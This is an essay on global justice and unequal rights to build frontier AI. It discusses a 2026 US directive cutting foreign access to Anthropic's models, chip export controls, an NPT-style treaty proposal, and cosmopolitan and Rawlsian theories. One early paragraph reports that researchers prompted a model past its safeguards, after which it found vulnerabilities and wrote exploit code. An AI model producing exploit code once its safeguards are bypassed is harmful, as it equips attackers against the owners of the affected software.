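# Global justice and unequal rights to develop frontier AI: cosmopolitan, Rawlsian and statist views

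## Who may build frontier AI, and the ideas needed to judge it

Global justice is the part of political philosophy concerned with what people and states owe one another across borders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems, and the US government decides which foreigners may buy many of the chips needed to make them. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of inequality is unjust, mostly because they already disagreed about world poverty, trade and natural resources. Few have written directly about frontier AI, so much of what their theories imply about it has to be inferred.

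### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the letter came from the Commerce Department, which runs most American export controls (a government's limits on selling or transferring chips, software or models to foreigners). The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic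 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the finding is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

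The first easing favoured Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations, more than 100 of them according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Foreign users had no access until the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The return of Mythos 5 is less clear. On 30 June only some US organisations had it, and Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government, but a company update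 the next day announced that access to both models was restored. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to the position before the order, with closer ties between company and government.

The order lasted less than three weeks, but people outside the United States noticed how little warning came with it. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that Canadians saw the order as a sign that relying on American technology is risky. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the decision a "massive wake-up call".

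### Five things a country may lack

What foreigners lost in June was the use of two finished models. Their governments remained free to let companies at home build a rival, if those companies had the means. Public argument about "access to AI" often runs such things together, and at least five need separating:

- A *development right* is a state's permission, under law or treaty, to have frontier AI built on its territory.
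- *Frontier capacity* is the chips, energy, skills, data and money needed to build it.
- *Access to finished models* means that a country's people, firms and government can use what others have built.
- *A share of the benefits* covers the income, medicines, better public services and tax revenue that frontier AI may produce.
- *A say in governance* is a part in making the rules about who may build what, and under which safeguards.

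A country can have any of these without most of the others. A poor state may hold a complete development right but have no capacity to use it. A Gulf state with ample money and energy may be unable to buy the chips. A country could receive cheap access and a generous share of the revenue under a treaty that forbids it to build anything. It could also sit on an international board that sets safety rules for systems its citizens cannot use. The June order even slightly reduced frontier capacity, because it barred a leading developer's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

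The dispute over who may build frontier AI concerns development rights and frontier capacity. People who think it acceptable for only a few countries to build it usually add that the others should be compensated with access to the results, a share of the benefits or a role in governance. Whether that compensation is enough depends on whether building frontier AI has a value that using it does not.

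The difference between lacking a right and lacking the means also affects who has to justify what. When a treaty denies a state permission to build, someone has made that decision and can owe the state reasons. A shortage of engineers or electricity may be due to the state's history, its own policies or bad luck, and no single party need be responsible. Export controls don't fit neatly into either category, because they leave a foreign state's legal permission intact but deliberately deny it the means to use it. The term *two-tier regime* therefore refers to an arrangement that lets some states develop frontier AI and forbids *or prevents* others from doing so.

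### How the law treats countries unequally

No treaty in force denies any state the right to develop frontier AI. Today's legal inequality comes from rules that limit states' capacity to develop it, above all their access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation from the US Commerce Department's export control office, sets out the reasoning. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips, and the valuable product is the model's weights, a set of numbers. A government that controls where the chips and weights go can therefore influence where frontier AI is built. American law applies even to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

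The Biden administration issued this regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule extended the export licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) counts eighteen close allies in the top tier, whose buyers needed no licence for chips, and twenty-three arms-embargoed states, including China and Russia, in the bottom tier, where officials would refuse licences by default. Every other country was in the middle tier, including most of the developing world. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that this tier also included Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

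From 2025 to 2027, each middle-tier country had an import quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, and could double it by signing an agreement with the United States. Smaller orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, needed no licence. Large American cloud companies could obtain a trusted status that let them build beyond the quota, but they could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25 per cent in the tier as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment observes that 50,000 chips would have covered much of the commercial use in most countries. The rule's designers wanted to give other countries enough access for ordinary business while keeping frontier capacity, meaning the largest clusters and the strongest systems, in the United States and a few allied countries.

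The Bureau's stated reasons were mainly about security. It argued that advanced models could make biological and chemical weapons easier to produce, support cyberattacks and help governments watch their citizens, and that any export, even to an ally, raised the risk of theft or diversion. It also argued that national security requires the United States to keep its technological lead. These two reasons should be judged separately, because a country with good security and no hostile intentions can answer concerns about theft but has no way to answer a policy meant to keep it behind.

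The quotas never came into operation. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although many accounts, including Völkerrechtsblog's, treat the May 2025 decision as the formal end. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in May 2026 still referred to a "non-enforcement policy".

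Meanwhile the treatment of China changed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials no longer presume to refuse exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor of the H100. They decide case by case, provided the exporter meets several conditions:

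- American customers must have enough supply of the chip, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

The Bureau explains that the conditions should keep the destination's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States in a way that harms American security. So the rule lets China have more chips in absolute terms but ties the amount to what Americans have. Companies outside China with a Chinese parent still face a presumption of refusal, so a Chinese firm's data centre in a third country may have a worse chance of a licence than one in China.

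The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s running at their rated speed. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence,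 because dealers there might pass them on to China. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

A shorter list of restricted countries has therefore replaced the worldwide three-tier scheme. Buyers in the five added countries are exempt from the licence requirement if they belong to a group headquartered in the United States, so an American company can put a data centre in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can, even if the two data centres present the same risk of theft. The June directive based its restrictions on people's nationality, the Diffusion Rule mainly on territory, and the November rule partly on the nationality of companies. The objection to treating people differently because of where they were born is strongest against the June directive, while theories about relations between states apply most directly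 to the Diffusion Rule.

### A proposed treaty on the nuclear model

All these rules come from one government. Völkerrechtsblog objects less to their content than to the fact that a middle-tier country had no court or forum in which to contest its place, and no right to an explanation. A treaty could meet that complaint and still produce two tiers. The standard precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

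Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adapts this model in four steps. States would first regulate their own developers. A company planning a training run above a computation threshold (Belfield takes 10^26 operations from existing rules) would have to notify its government. Later it might also have to submit a risk assessment, secure the model against theft, open its data centres to audits and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by allowing only states with a certified regime to import advanced chips. A registry would identify each chip, and auditors would track its changes of owner. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together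 in a public-private partnership.

Who could build frontier AI under this plan depends on how much of it states adopt. With the Secure Chips Agreement alone, any state that regulated its developers and accepted monitoring could buy the chips and try. A state that refused could not import them, and would lose the ability both to train models and to run them for large numbers of users, since both take the same chips. The partnership would restrict who can build much further. It would concentrate frontier training in secure facilities under American leadership, with agreements with adversaries coming late, so a certified state outside the alliance might have chips, access and benefits without helping to build frontier AI.

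The chips agreement is easier to defend than the nuclear treaty in one respect. An excluded state could earn certification by changing its conduct, whereas membership of the nuclear club depends on a past date, so nothing a state does now can change its status. This openness is partly formal, however. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country 50,000 H100-equivalents. At that cost, most certified states could never use their permission. Völkerrechtsblog also warns that even published and principled standards sort countries into classes, and that technologically strong states will have the most influence over what counts as principled.

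The plan also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that progress will keep requiring ever more computing power from a very concentrated supply chain. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made the large clusters unnecessary, controlling chips would be much less effective. In any case, it does little to constrain a state that can make its own advanced chips.

### Rawls's theory of justice within one society

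Judging whether any of these arrangements is unjust requires an account of when inequality is unjust. Most writers on global justice either extend or argue against the account of the American philosopher John Rawls, who set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised it until *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Rawls devised it for a single society, which he assumed for simplicity to be closed, meaning that people enter it by birth and leave it by death.

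Rawls's theory is about the *basic structure*, the main institutions that shape people's life prospects. These include the constitution, property law, the family and the organisation of the economy. Rawls starts with these institutions because they affect people deeply from birth, and nobody chooses the ones they are born under. Children of rich and poor parents have different prospects before they have done anything to deserve them.

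To find fair principles for the basic structure, Rawls proposes a thought experiment, the *original position*, in which representatives of the citizens meet to agree on the principles of their society. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but behind a "veil of ignorance" they don't know the class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life of the person each represents. Rawls argues that whatever they agree on will be fair, because nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage.

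The representatives use *primary goods*, the things that citizens need whatever their aims, to measure how well a person would do under each proposal. They cannot use happiness or success because they do not know what the person wants from life. The primary goods Rawls lists are basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let people feel they count as equals.

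Rawls argues that the representatives would choose two principles:

1. Each person has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the vote.
2. Social and economic inequalities are just only on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under *fair equality of opportunity*, so that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chances whatever class they come from. And they must benefit the worst-off group as much as possible, which is the *difference principle*.

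The order is strict, so a society may not give up basic liberties for more income, however large the gain, or sacrifice fair opportunity in order to raise the incomes of the poorest. The difference principle is used only to choose among arrangements that meet these earlier requirements.

The difference principle permits large inequalities, but only if they improve the position of the worst-off more than any alternative would. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among three economic systems. The first gives both groups an income of 10. The second gives the worse-off group 14 and the better-off group 30. The third gives them 12 and 60. Under the difference principle, the society should choose the second, because the worse-off group gets the most there. A strict egalitarian would prefer the first, although everyone is poorer under it, and someone who wanted the largest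 total income would choose the third.

Rawls first argued that the representatives would be cautious because they choose once, for a whole life, with no basis for estimating their odds of ending up in any given position. He thought it rational in such conditions to compare options by their worst outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that this rule leads to absurd choices elsewhere, since a person who followed it would avoid any risk of disaster, however remote. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the highest average well-being. Rawls later based the difference principle more on reciprocity, the idea that those who do better should do so on terms that those who do worse have reason to accept. One can therefore accept the principle without accepting Rawls's first view of rational choice under uncertainty.

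### Among whom, through which institutions, of what goods

Before anyone can apply the difference principle, or a rival to it, to an inequality such as one created by a chip quota, they must first settle whose shares to compare, which institutions are responsible for those shares, and what the shares consist of. Every theory of distributive justice answers these questions, even if only by assumption. Within a single society, Rawls compares the shares of its citizens, holds its basic structure responsible for them, and measures them in primary goods.

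Judging whether an inequality is unjust requires deciding whose positions to compare. Suppose American chip rules leave a nurse in Jakarta with worse medical software and lower pay than she would otherwise have had. If principles limiting inequality apply among all persons, the gap between her and a nurse in Ohio itself needs justifying. If they apply only among fellow citizens, each nurse's share should be compared with those of her compatriots, and the Indonesian nurse's claim on Americans is of some other kind, perhaps to relief from severe need. One can also ask whether Indonesia and the United States, as whole societies, stand in fair relations, without comparing the nurses.

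A philosopher's answer to the question about institutions often determines their answer to the question about persons. Many philosophers hold that duties to limit inequality arise only among people who share certain institutions, though they disagree about which: a state that makes and enforces law over them, a scheme of economic cooperation, or any body of rules that shapes their lives as deeply as the basic structure does. On such a view, whether these duties apply between the two nurses depends on what connects them. They live under different governments, but the chips in both their countries come from one supply chain, and a licensing office in Washington can decide what reaches Jakarta. Other philosophers think that shared institutions are at most a means of carrying out duties that people owe one another simply as persons, so the supply chain matters much less to them.

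Rawls's primary goods belong to individuals. Development rights belong to states, and frontier capacity mostly to companies, so neither is on his list. Applying his principles to them requires showing how they affect goods that are on the list, such as incomes, careers or the social bases of self-respect. Within a state, Rawls also distinguishes a liberty, which must be the same for every citizen, from its worth to the person who holds it, which varies with wealth and position. Extending this distinction to states and AI is an inference that Rawls did not make, but it fits closely. A development right resembles the liberty, and frontier capacity determines what that right is worth to the state that holds it.

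## Cosmopolitan egalitarianism: citizenship should not decide who gains from AI

Cosmopolitan egalitarians hold that principles limiting inequality apply among all people in the world, so they would compare the nurse in Jakarta directly with the nurse in Ohio. In their view, the nurses' different citizenship does not justify a gap in pay or tools.

The American political theorist Charles Beitz gave one of the most influential defences of this view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). In a 1999 afterword, Beitz explains that it is a view about judging institutions by impartially weighing the claims of everyone they affect. People who accept it can still oppose a world government and feel more loyal to their own country than to others.

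### The world economy as a shared scheme

Rawls worked out his principles for a closed society, and there are two ways to go on once societies are open to one another. As the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, describes them, Rawls's way is to settle the principles of each society first and then hold a second session on relations among societies. The other way is to begin with one original position for the whole world, where the parties could even ask whether there should be separate states. Beitz takes the second way, by this argument:

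1. Principles of distributive justice apply where social activity produces benefits and burdens that would not otherwise exist, and where institutions that people cannot easily avoid help to divide them.
2. International trade, investment and finance produce such benefits and burdens. Tariff agreements, monetary institutions and the rules that give governments control of their territory all affect who gets them.
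3. National borders therefore do not mark the edge of social cooperation, so they cannot mark the limit of the duties that cooperation creates.
4. The parties in the original position should be as ignorant of their citizenship as they are of their class or race.
5. Rawls's reasons for the difference principle do not depend on the size of the group. If they are good reasons within one society, the parties would choose the principle for the world, and global inequalities would be just only if they benefited the world's worst-off group as much as possible.

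"Cooperation" here need not be voluntary or benefit everyone involved. Beitz notes that the slaves of an ancient Greek city neither joined it willingly nor necessarily gained from it, yet the requirements of justice surely applied to the city. Likewise, a poor country can be part of the scheme even if trade has made it poorer. Its formal freedom to leave makes little difference, since a country that depends on one export crop could ruin itself by withdrawing.

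This description dates from 1979, before frontier AI, but the chip industry fits it well. Its designers, factories, suppliers and customers are in many countries, and what each earns depends partly on patent law, trade rules and export licences. By inference, a global difference principle would govern income from AI.

In 1982 the British philosopher Brian Barry objected that trade is not the kind of cooperation that creates duties of fair play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his examples. The Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe exchanged pottery and weapons with their neighbours, and the spice trade linked East and West for centuries, but nobody thinks the buyers and sellers formed a single enterprise with such duties. A free exchange presumably benefits both sides and leaves nothing more to share out. Barry thought that duties of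 fair play arise when people provide public goods together or insure one another against misfortune, and that rich countries could expect to lose from any worldwide insurance scheme.

Beitz replies that the world economy also includes rules and institutions that set the terms on which countries trade, and that countries cannot realistically avoid them. As for insurance, the rich could expect to lose from many such schemes within their own countries too. Rawls does not let them refuse for that reason, because the parties in the original position reason as equals who do not know what they own.

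This answers Barry only where the rules affect people deeply enough, and Beitz accepts that there is a threshold. If two self-sufficient countries begin to trade a few apples for pears, neither suddenly owes the other a share of everything it produces. Strong duties begin once people live under economic institutions that they did not choose and that greatly affect their prospects. A country where a few people pay for an American chatbot is close to the case of apples and pears. A country whose hospitals and firms run on American models and chips, on terms set in Washington, is much more subject to such institutions. Barry's objection is therefore strongest against applying the difference principle to AI in countries that so far use little of it, although those countries may already be closely tied to the world economy in other ways.

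The 1999 afterword also changes the role of interdependence in the argument. Beitz no longer thinks that the amount of trade explains why principles of justice apply. He now argues that people need some international basic structure, and that the task is to find principles for it that free and equal persons could accept. Facts about trade and institutions show only that such principles would have something to regulate. This change makes the argument less vulnerable to Barry's criticism, but also brings it closer to the view that shared institutions were never the source of the duty.

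### Birthplace without shared institutions

Nobody chooses where to be born. In 1989, Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", alongside race, gender and social class (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He concludes that a global institutional order is justified only if no feasible alternative would do better for those in the worst position.

The British philosopher Simon Caney argues that inequality can be unfair even between people who share no institutions. In a thought experiment from 2005, he imagines two separate economic systems, one rich and one extremely poor, that know of each other but have no contact. A person in the rich system has much more than someone in the poor one who is equally gifted, works as hard and has the same needs. Caney sees no reason why the richer person is entitled to more. If he is right, the lack of contact does not make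 the difference fair. *Cosmopolitan justice and equalizing opportunities* defends a principle that fits this judgement. Caney argues there that it is unfair if some people have worse opportunities because of their national or civic identity.

Kok-Chor Tan reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, which is that states expect others to respect their sovereignty and borders. He argues that people can reasonably reject a global order that requires this of them while turning the accident of birth into an advantage for others. Both philosophers are close to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) apply the argument from birthplace directly to AI in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, but they argue that everyone has a claim to a material benefit from the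 technology, which they distinguish from a say in governing it.

The choice between these arguments matters for export controls. Suppose a country had never dealt with any other and invented frontier AI by itself. The argument from cooperation implies that its citizens would owe foreigners help in need and perhaps a share of natural resources, but no share of the gains from AI. Caney's argument implies that their advantage would need justifying like any other. No country is in that position today, so both arguments imply that much the same gaps are unjust. But governments can move towards it by cutting ties. If duties of fair shares depended only on cooperation, a government could hope to reduce what it owed foreigners by refusing to trade with them. Caney's argument rules this out because it does not base the duty on trade.

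The philosopher Michael Blake objects to views like Caney's with almost the same thought experiment, but he draws a different conclusion. In his version, the world has become fully just, on whatever account of justice one prefers, when the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is therefore much richer than the average person elsewhere. If equality is owed to people simply as people, the Atlanteans must hand over diamonds until everyone is equal. Many people find this hard to believe, because it implies that a just world became unjust when its inhabitants learned that some strangers were doing better, even though nobody had lost anything.

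Caney's example is persuasive partly because the poorer system is extremely poor. If the rest of the world were sick and the Atlanteans had the cure, most people would say the Atlanteans had to share it. But this judgement does not settle the dispute, because a humanitarian duty to relieve severe need would explain it equally well. The hard case for Caney is a world where everyone lives decently and some people, thanks to AI, live far better. Caney would still call this unfair if birthplace decided who lived better. People who disagree usually think inequality is objectionable only when it affects how people stand towards one another, for example by letting some dominate others.

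### From gold mines to chips, data and models

Beitz also has an argument about natural resources that would apply even if countries had no economic relations. It runs as follows:

1. A society's prosperity comes partly from what its members do together and partly from the resources it finds on its territory. Nature has spread these resources unevenly.
2. No one deserves to have been born above a gold mine. People do not deserve their talents either, but talents are part of the person who has them, and a pianist can take a pride in playing that nobody can take in the diamonds under the back garden. Resources are not part of anyone, and somebody has to take possession of them before they are of use.
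3. When resources are scarce, taking them leaves less for other people. Those who take them therefore owe the others a justification.
4. A society needs adequate resources to run just institutions and to meet its members' basic needs.
5. Representatives of societies who did not know what lay under their own land would agree to share. Each person would start with an equal claim to the world's resources, and unequal shares would be acceptable only if they benefited the people left with least.

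The parties here represent societies, as in Rawls's second session, so the argument does not assume a single worldwide scheme of cooperation. Beitz admits that the argument counts against the United Nations resolution giving countries "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources, although the resolution was meant to protect developing countries from exploitation by foreign companies.

Chips, data and models play roughly the same role in AI as ore and oil do in older industries, but people make them. Armstrong, in *Natural Resources*, defines natural resources, as international law commonly does, as objects that humans did not create. The metals in a chip meet this definition, and so do the gas or sunlight that powers a data centre. Finished chips, data and models do not, and the argument about natural resources fails for each of them in a slightly different way.

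Chips are scarce in the way step 3 requires, since a chip running in Texas cannot also run in Nairobi. But engineers designed them and factories produced them, and people who make something have a claim to it that people who merely find something lack.

Data come closer, because AI companies gathered large amounts of text written by other people, many of them in countries that build no frontier AI. If those people have a claim, it is to a return on what they contributed, which is different from everyone's equal claim to natural resources. Copying a text also leaves the original where it was, so the gathering did not leave less for others, as mining does.

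A model's weights take a great deal of work to produce, but they too can be copied without loss. The company that holds them therefore cannot cite scarcity as a reason to withhold them, though it can cite the scarcity of the chips needed to run the model for millions of people. The fact that the weights can be copied does not make the model a natural resource.

Part of the natural-resources argument does apply to AI, since birth in a country with leading AI companies is as undeserved as birth above a gold mine. An American who has never written a line of code may still gain from higher tax revenue and better services, and did no more to earn them than the nurse in Jakarta did. But this repeats the argument from birthplace, which doesn't depend on the analogy to gold. The natural-resources argument adds a claim on minerals and energy, which account for only part of the value of AI. Even the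 practical importance of that claim is uncertain. By 1999 Beitz thought it unsettled whether natural resources make countries prosperous, since resource-rich developing countries have tended to grow more slowly than other developing countries.

### Superior technology and past choices

People in countries that lead in AI may reply that they earned the lead. Beitz considers a general form of this reply, in which a wealthy nation claims more than a global difference principle would give it because its technology, organisation and efficiency are superior. If the point is only that people will not innovate without rewards, the principle already allows for that. If large profits for AI companies are needed to produce cheap medicines or better harvests for the poorest, and nothing else would help them more, the profits are just.

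The reply is more serious when it rests on entitlement, the idea that people may keep what they have made by their own labour or acquired through free exchange. Beitz answers with the argument Rawls makes against this idea within a single country, that what people earn depends heavily on talents and starting positions they did nothing to deserve. The argument looks stronger across borders, where starting positions differ much more. It will not persuade libertarians who reject it within a country. But even on their view, entitlement depends on how people came to own what they started with, and Beitz doubts that natural resources were ever fairly shared or that anyone has put right the effects of past plunder.

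Another objection is that global equality ignores national responsibility. Imagine two countries that were equally rich in 1980. One taxed its citizens to pay for universities, power stations and chip factories, while the other spent the money on consumption. Today only the first can build frontier AI. If it must share its gains until the worst-off in both countries do as well as possible, its citizens' sacrifice was partly for the other country's benefit. Rawls made a similar objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that peoples largely determine their own prosperity by their decisions on saving, education and population, and that making one people compensate another would disrespect those decisions.

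Cosmopolitans reply that many of the people affected by a national policy did not choose it. Rawls would respect the decisions of some peoples that are not democracies, so individuals may be poor because of policies they had no part in making. Tan argues that Rawls went too far here, because tolerating illiberal beliefs within a liberal society does not justify respecting illiberal political systems. Even in a democracy, some citizens voted against the policy, and those who are now twenty were not born when the government adopted it. Rawls thinks it unfair for children within a society to have worse chances because their parents were poor or imprudent, and cosmopolitans see no reason to judge differently when a government was imprudent.

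A second answer comes from Beitz, who doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the effects of a country's own policies from those of its place in the world economy. Even if domestic policy mattered most, that would affect how outsiders should help more than whether they have a duty to help.

These answers do not fully answer the objection. If outsiders always evened out the results, a people's decisions would make little difference to its members' lives, and self-government would lose part of its point. Some cosmopolitans may accept that loss, and others may let countries keep a limited advantage from past saving. Either way, the objection can justify only inequalities that result from a country's own choices. It cannot justify the quotas in the American AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to a middle-tier country however wisely it had invested.

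### Governments and the people they govern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) distinguishes international justice, which concerns what states owe each other, from global justice, which concerns what human beings owe each other. Cosmopolitans start from global justice. Beitz stresses that a global difference principle applies to persons, and that the world's worst-off group need not be the population of any state. That group may include poor people in middle-income countries and exclude rich people in poor ones. The principle therefore does not require transfers from rich countries to poor countries as such, and it may require a poor country to reduce inequality among its own citizens.

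Beitz also denies that states have a right to autonomy like that of persons. He sees a state as a set of institutions within which people pursue their aims, so its claim to be left alone depends on how just those institutions are. It follows that a government cannot demand a right to develop frontier AI merely because it is sovereign, and must show that holding the right would be good for people. No cosmopolitan cited here draws this conclusion about AI.

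The cosmopolitan case for allowing a country to build AI depends on who would benefit. One government might get systems that work well in local languages, or gain tax revenue that it spends on clinics. Another might keep the revenue for the ruling family and use the systems to watch its critics. The case would be strong in the first country and weak or absent in the second, even though both governments would have the same legal permission.

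Pogge argues that two rules of international law reward people who seize power by force and help oppressive governments keep it. The "resource privilege" lets whoever holds effective power in a country sell its natural resources and give the buyer legal ownership. The "borrowing privilege" lets them take on debts that the country must repay. A treaty that gave every effective government a right to host frontier AI and collect the income could have a similar effect. The parallel is closest where a foreign company supplies the chips and the engineers, because a ruler can then collect rent from a data centre much as from an oil well. It is weaker where the work depends on skilled citizens, who can leave or bargain.

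People do not lose their claims because they have a bad government. Beitz says there may be no duty to send aid that a corrupt regime would waste, but only because sending it would not achieve its aim. The duty to the people remains, and outsiders should look for other means of helping them. AI may well provide some, since a company can offer medical advice or lessons over a phone without going through a ministry, unless the regime blocks it. So a good reason to keep a government from building frontier AI is not by itself a reason to keep its people from using it. The US directive of June 2026 withheld use from foreigners regardless of what kind of government they had, which is hard to reconcile with any form of cosmopolitanism unless the danger was serious and no narrower measure would have addressed it.

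### When cosmopolitans can accept two tiers

If a state's right to develop frontier AI matters only through its effects on people, there is no basic reason to give every state the same right. A global difference principle ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group does under each. Equal rights to build might do little for that group, because most states lack the capacity to use them. Letting only a few states build, and requiring them to share the proceeds, might do much more for the poor, even if it had no effect on catastrophic risk. If so, a cosmopolitan who holds the difference principle should prefer this two-tier regime.

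The test is strict, though, because the worst-off must do at least as well as they would under any feasible alternative. Being better off than they are now is not enough, since nearly any spread of useful technology might achieve that. A treaty that offered poor countries cheap access to models would fail the test if negotiators could also have secured them a share of the revenue without losing the access.

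Promises to share also have to be reliable, which is difficult when the states making them hold all the capacity. Beitz discusses a related problem with redistribution in general, which is that citizens of a rich country may refuse to contribute without assurance that other rich countries will. Beitz prefers to build redistribution into the rules of trade and finance, because such institutions can enforce compliance by shutting out those who cheat. One of the possible mechanisms Beitz lists is transferring technology on concessional terms. By extension, Belfield's proposed chips agreement could make imports conditional on sharing as well as on safety. That would put pressure on a frontier state that buys its chips abroad, but much less on the United States and its allies, who control most of the supply and would be doing the excluding.

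Existing American rules were not written to pass such a test, and they do not require American companies to share their gains. The rules may still benefit the world's poorest, for example by keeping dangerous tools away from attackers. Cosmopolitans would want evidence of that benefit and a reason to think less unequal rules would not have achieved it.

Income is also only one of Rawls's primary goods. If control of frontier AI let a few governments dictate policy to the rest, people elsewhere could lose political power and self-respect even as their incomes rose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some cosmopolitans separated Rawls's distributive principles from his account of political rights, because the world has no common political system in which to hold them. A cosmopolitan who makes that separation can still count the loss of power among the disadvantages of the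 worst-off, but cannot treat it as a breach of equal liberty that no gain in income could justify.

Fair equality of opportunity is easier to extend across borders, and it may pose the biggest problem for a two-tier regime. Applied worldwide, it would give a talented student in Jakarta the same chance of a career in frontier AI as an equally talented and motivated student in California. Confining the work to a few countries threatens that chance, unless companies there recruit from everywhere and their governments let the recruits in. The June directive did the opposite by also covering Anthropic's foreign employees. Cosmopolitans who accept two tiers of states therefore have reason to insist on open hiring, open universities and generous visas in the upper tier. Rawls ranks fair opportunity above the difference principle, so higher incomes for the poorest would not make up for closing these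 careers to foreigners.

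## Rawls's law of peoples: equal standing without equal shares

Rawls answered Beitz and Pogge in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that one society may be much richer than another without any injustice between them. In his view, societies owe each other mainly respect for their equal standing, plus help for those that cannot yet govern themselves decently. Rawls died in 2002 and did not write about frontier AI, so the applications to chips and models in this section are inferences from his principles.

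Rawls speaks of *peoples* and avoids the word "states". Traditionally, a sovereign state could go to war for its own interests and treat its inhabitants as it pleased. A people, in his sense, accepts limits on both powers and offers others terms that it believes they could accept as equals. He distinguishes five kinds of society:

- *Liberal peoples* are constitutional democracies.
- *Decent peoples* are not liberal, but they are not aggressive, they honour human rights, and they consult every group in society through representative bodies. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan.
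- *Outlaw states* use war to advance their interests, or violate the human rights of their own inhabitants.
- *Burdened societies* have a history, culture or economy that makes decent government very hard to achieve.
- *Benevolent absolutisms* respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples *well-ordered*, and only they are full members of the international society he describes. A non-democratic country with money and energy for data centres could therefore have the same standing as Canada if it met his tests of decency.

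### What the representatives of peoples choose

Once each society has its own principles, Rawls uses a second original position, in which representatives of peoples choose principles for relations among societies. He runs it once for liberal peoples and once for decent ones, to show that both would accept the same principles. Behind the veil of ignorance, the representatives do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. Presumably they also would not know whether their people has any leading AI companies.

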